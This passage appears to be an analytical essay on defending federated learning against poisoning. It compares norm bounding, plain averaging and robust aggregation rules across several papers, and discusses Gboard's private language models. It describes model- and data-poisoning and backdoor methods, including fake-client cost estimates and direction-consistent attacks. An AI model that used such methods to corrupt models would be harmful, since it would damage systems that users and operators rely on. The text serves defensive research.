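Shejwalkar and colleagues selected 25 or 50 clients per round, and they attribute plain averaging's resistance to attacks to the many rounds that included no attacker. But they say production systems select up to 5,000 clients per round, and Gboard's 2023 models used at least 6,500. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, nearly half of Gboard's rounds would include an attacker.

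Without clipping, larger rounds make a model poisoner more dangerous, as Shejwalkar and colleagues found in their tests. A larger round is more likely to include an attacker, and a single enormous update can ruin the model however many honest clients take part. Even with 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, the server has a 92% chance of selecting an attacker at least once in 500 rounds.

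With norm bounding, the size of the round hardly matters, because at a given malicious share, the most that attackers can move the model per round is the same on average whether they appear rarely among 50 clients or often among 5,000. The second premise is therefore a much weaker defense of plain averaging than it looks. Norm bounding doesn't depend on that premise, only on a low malicious share.

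*XFED* (2026), a paper on attackers who don't coordinate, also attributes some of its results to random selection leaving few or no attackers in some rounds. It simulated 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and selected 1% per round. But with 100 clients per round, about 20 would be malicious on average, and a round with none would almost never occur. Random selection keeps attackers out of most rounds only if their share is far below 20%.

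### The tests at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues used three classification tasks. For FEMNIST, they used data from 3,400 writers and split each writer's data among ten clients. For Purchase, the model sorts shopping records, each with 600 yes-or-no features, into 100 classes.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 3.4 |
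| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 0.5 |

As the last column shows, 0.01% of the clients is less than one client on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, and the paper doesn't explain how it simulated that share. If it rounded up to one client, the real share on CIFAR-10 was 0.1% and the test was harder than reported. It could also have had an attacker appear just often enough to average 0.01%.

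Their model poisoning attack, projected gradient ascent, trains the model to make more errors on correctly labeled data. It then scales the resulting update to exactly the server's threshold, which the attacker knows. They also ran three older attacks that start from the average of the honest updates available to the attacker and push it in a harmful direction. For data poisoning, they mislabeled examples and added noisy copies, because more mislabeled data produces longer and more harmful updates.

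With norm bounding, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three tasks at the realistic shares of malicious clients. According to the results section, the same was true for shares up to 1%, but according to the introduction, it was true in most settings. *Multi-Krum*, which averages several updates that lie close to the others, and the trimmed mean performed about as well but need more computation. At a share of 10%, norm bounding lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about as much on CIFAR-10.

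In a longer test, Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm bounding and was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. The share of malicious clients was ten times what they consider realistic for model poisoning. Still, production training can last longer than 5,000 rounds, and elsewhere they call a drop of 3 to 7 points, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system, which would include a loss of 4 points.

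The results for plain averaging are harder to interpret because the paper's introduction and results section give different figures. According to the introduction, model poisoning at 0.01% reduced accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%, a loss of 10 points. The results section puts the loss at about 2 points, from 82.3%. For data poisoning at 0.1%, the introduction gives a loss of 2 points and the results section about 5. The introduction also reports that model poisoning reduced accuracy on Purchase by 9 points, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that plain averaging is highly robust.

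The accuracy measure may explain part of the difference. It is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that reached 80% in round 199 and was useless from round 200 on would still score 80%. The measured drop in accuracy therefore depends on how early the server happens to select an attacker. This measure makes sense if the operator saves every version of the model and can recognize the best one, but it is weak evidence of whether training survives the attack.

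These doubts affect the case for using no defense at all and strengthen the case for norm bounding, which prevents one selected phone from ending the training run.

### Accuracy and computing cost without an attack

A defense runs in every round, and nobody attacks in the great majority of rounds, so its drawbacks when there is no attack matter a lot. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. In the table, $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of clients per round.

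| Rule | Accuracy | Server's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | $O(d)$ |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | $O(d)$ |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | $O(dn\log n)$ |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | $O(dn^2)$ |
| DnC | 86.1% | $O(d)$ |
| Median of each parameter | 84.2% | $O(dn\log n)$ |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | $O(dn^2)$ |
| Majority vote of certified models | 74.2% | $O(d)$ |
| CRFL | 64.1% | $O(d)$ |
| Krum | 46.9% | $O(dn^2)$ |

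DnC finds the direction in which updates differ most and discards the outliers, while Bulyan combines Krum with a form of trimming. Norm bounding is the only defense in the table that matches plain averaging in both accuracy and computation. The table lists its theoretical robustness as not established, whereas Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean have convergence proofs. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that those proofs are said to cover up to 25% malicious clients, but in their own tests the rules did no better than norm bounding even at much lower percentages.

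The $O(d)$ entries omit the number of clients because every rule has to read all $n$ updates. For 5,000 clients, norm bounding computes 5,000 norms, while Multi-Krum computes the distances between about 12.5 million pairs of updates. Norm bounding also needs less memory, because the server can clip each update, add it to a running total and delete it. A trimmed mean needs every client's value for a parameter before it can discard the extremes. The smallest Gboard models have 2.4 million parameters, so storing 5,000 updates would take about 48 GB at four bytes per number.

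A company with large data centers, however, could sort 5,000 values for each of 2.4 million parameters, so the amount of computation is a weaker objection to the trimmed mean than to Multi-Krum. The stronger practical objection to both is that they are hard to combine with secure aggregation.

In a 2023 comparison of eight alternative robust rules, Li and colleagues found that every rule did much worse when clients had different kinds of data, and that some failed even without attackers. Data varies widely between phones, so an operator could lose more accuracy to such a defense than to the attacks it prevents. The comparison didn't include norm bounding with a plain average.

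### Backdoors and organizations

The conclusion covers only untargeted attacks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors. A backdoor triggered by rare inputs can succeed without lowering overall accuracy, so an accuracy loss below one point is not evidence that such an attack failed. Only other experiments suggest that planting one would take a very long time when 0.01% of clients are malicious.

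"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) treats federations of organizations separately. Model poisoning would require an attacker to break into a bank or hospital and stay there, or the organization itself to break its contract. The paper considers both too unlikely to test. Its experiments for this setting cover only data poisoning, with 50 organizations that all took part in every round. Some of the organizations' customers supplied poisoned data, either spread evenly across the organizations or concentrated in a few. Accuracy barely changed, even with plain averaging.

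Contracts and professional security make an attack less likely, but they don't limit the damage if one happens. With plain averaging, an attacker needs only one round. One malicious bank in a consortium of 30 is about 330 times the 0.01% share considered realistic for phones. Clipping is still worthwhile for such a consortium because it has so little downside, but the experiments at 0.01% are no evidence that it is enough.

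### Cheap fake clients

Houmansadr later co-wrote *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), a paper on systems that can't keep fake clients out. It accepts that an attacker can't add large numbers of fake clients to Gboard or Siri, but argues that applications built on third-party code, or on networked devices such as traffic cameras and routers, may be easier targets.

Their calculation assumes that an attacker can rent a hacked device for $1 and that 1% of such devices run the application under attack. To get 100 real clients with real data, the attacker has to rent 10,000 devices for $10,000. If fake clients are enough, the attacker can install the application on about 100 devices for about $100. They also propose a mixture, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients,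 which use them to compute more harmful updates.

They tested these attackers against norm bounding on CIFAR-10, with about 1,000 honest clients, 25 clients per round and a threshold of 0.5. In each case, 10% of all clients were malicious.

| Malicious clients | Cost | Model's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 real, about 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 3 real, 108 fake | $300 | 46.2% |
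| 5 real, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 real | $10,000 | 41.7% |

In a similar setup, Shejwalkar and colleagues' model reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack. If the accuracy without an attack was about the same here, the attack with only fake clients did roughly three-quarters as much damage as the one that cost about 90 times as much. A tighter threshold helped only a little. On FEMNIST, with 30% of clients under the attacker's control, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.5 reduced the accuracy loss from 34.6 points to 29.9.

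The case for norm bounding depends on how well the operator can verify devices. With good verification, clipping alone may be enough against untargeted attacks. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to buy a 10% share of the devices for the price of a few restaurant meals, and clipping alone won't protect the model.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) observe in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that existing attacks are weakened because the malicious updates point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out. Their attack keeps the direction consistent and needs no knowledge of honest clients. It broke eight defenses, and the researchers could adapt it to break new defenses designed against it. Norm bounding is weakest against persistent pushes in one direction, so the small losses found in earlier tests at realistic shares of malicious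 clients need retesting with attacks of this kind.

### An independent benchmark with many attackers

In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defenses against 15 attacks. They used at most 50 clients, all of which took part in every round, and in one series of tests they varied the malicious share from 10% to 48%. A phone network operates under very different conditions, but the results show which defenses still work if attackers are more common than assumed.

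The table averages results over several attacks, two training algorithms and both similar and dissimilar client data. The first two columns of figures show ordinary accuracy under model poisoning (higher is better). The last two show how often targeted data poisoning, mostly backdoors, succeeded (lower is better). In the *FLTrust* defense, the server trains on a small clean data set and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own.

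| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

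Against untargeted attacks, norm bounding beat both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean on both data sets, which supports the claim that these rules don't protect better even though they need more computation. But FLTrust and DnC did better still, so the claim doesn't extend to every alternative. Against targeted attacks, norm bounding was hardly better than no defense, while Multi-Krum and FLAME helped a lot. The original argument left out backdoors, and including them greatly changes which defense looks best.

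Zhang, Liu and colleagues also measured running time on a small digit classifier. They describe clipping methods as fast. Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long, although the earlier comparison lists its computation as $O(d)$. The slowest defense, DeepSight, which analyzes each client's network in detail, took 1.7 million times as long.

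### What Gboard clips for

Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended norm bounding but wrote that plain averaging was the only rule applications used in practice. That claim is slightly too strong, because Google had by then trained a production language model with DP-FedAvg, which clips updates for privacy.

By 2023, Google had extended clipping and noise to all of Gboard's neural next-word models. Xu and colleagues report on more than 20 language models with between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. Google trained them with DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which adds noise that is correlated across rounds. Google chose this method because DP-FedAvg's privacy calculation requires the server to select phones uniformly at random, which Google's server can't do. With DP-FTRL, the privacy guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass before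 it takes part again.

The models used a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. Google used quantile tracking to find a clipping threshold, then usually fixed it for the final run. The threshold for British English was 5. Adjusting the threshold during training worked in some cases, but a German model trained that way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

In live tests, the private models for American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English did about as well as the earlier non-private neural models. The rate at which users picked a suggested word changed by less than 0.4% in either direction. An operator of this size can evidently use clipping and noise with very little loss of accuracy.

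Xu and colleagues state the guarantees as *zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP), which describes the privacy loss with a single number, $\rho$. Smaller values are stronger. The models had values between 0.2 and 2, and a $\rho$ of 0.89 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 9.01$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. These values also limit data poisoning. If an outcome has probability $p$ without one phone's data, and $\rho$ is below $\ln(1/p)$, a standard property of zCDP limits its probability with that phone's data to

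$$\exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)} - \sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\right)$$

For the Spanish model, with $\rho = 0.35$, one phone can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most 8.9%. For the model for Portugal, with $\rho = 1.86$, the limit is 54%. A group of $k$ phones multiplies $\rho$ by $k^2$, so four phones are enough to remove the limit on a 1% outcome even for the Spanish model, where a 0.01% share is 421 phones.

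The guarantee places no limit on model poisoning. In the published algorithm, each phone clips its own update, and the server doesn't check the result. Xu and colleagues accordingly say that the guarantee holds for well-behaved clients. A timer on the phone also enforces the waiting period of 48 to 144 hours between contributions. A hacked phone could skip the clipping and ignore the timer. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, so the server couldn't have measured the norms of their updates without additional proofs. Gboard's clipping wasn't norm bounding, because the server didn't enforce the limit.

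No operator seems to have stated publicly that it clips updates to stop attackers. Google's researchers proposed norm bounding as a defense in 2019, but the account of Gboard gives privacy as the only reason for clipping. Intel's OpenFL, a federated learning system, aims to prevent model poisoning by instead running the training in trusted hardware on the clients, so the server can verify which code produced an update before accepting it.

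### Gboard since 2023

*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) introduced a way of correlating the noise that gives stronger privacy at similar accuracy. It also reports that by May 2025 Google had replaced all of Gboard's older federated language models with differentially private ones.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger change, a production system in which phones no longer compute updates. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it with a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. Trusted hardware in Google's data centers decrypts the data only for those programs and runs the whole training process. The programs appear in a public log, so outsiders can check how they protect privacy. Google reports faster training, better accuracy and stronger privacy guarantees than with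 the old system.

Daly and colleagues present this as an improvement in privacy and efficiency, but it also changes the threat from malicious clients. A hacked phone can no longer send an arbitrary update, because the approved program computes the update from the phone's data. That program also clips the update, as private training requires, so the phone can't skip this step. Because the server collects the data before training starts, it can decide how often to use each phone's data without relying on a timer on the phone.

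If the trusted hardware is secure, model poisoning therefore largely becomes data poisoning, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses. The attacker can still upload any text. The relevant limit from the original argument is then 0.1% of clients instead of 0.01%, but even that may be too low here because a hacked phone can invent as much false data as the system accepts. Clipping in the data center would limit the effect of each false upload, but a group of hacked phones could still push the model toward a chosen answer on phrases that few other people type.
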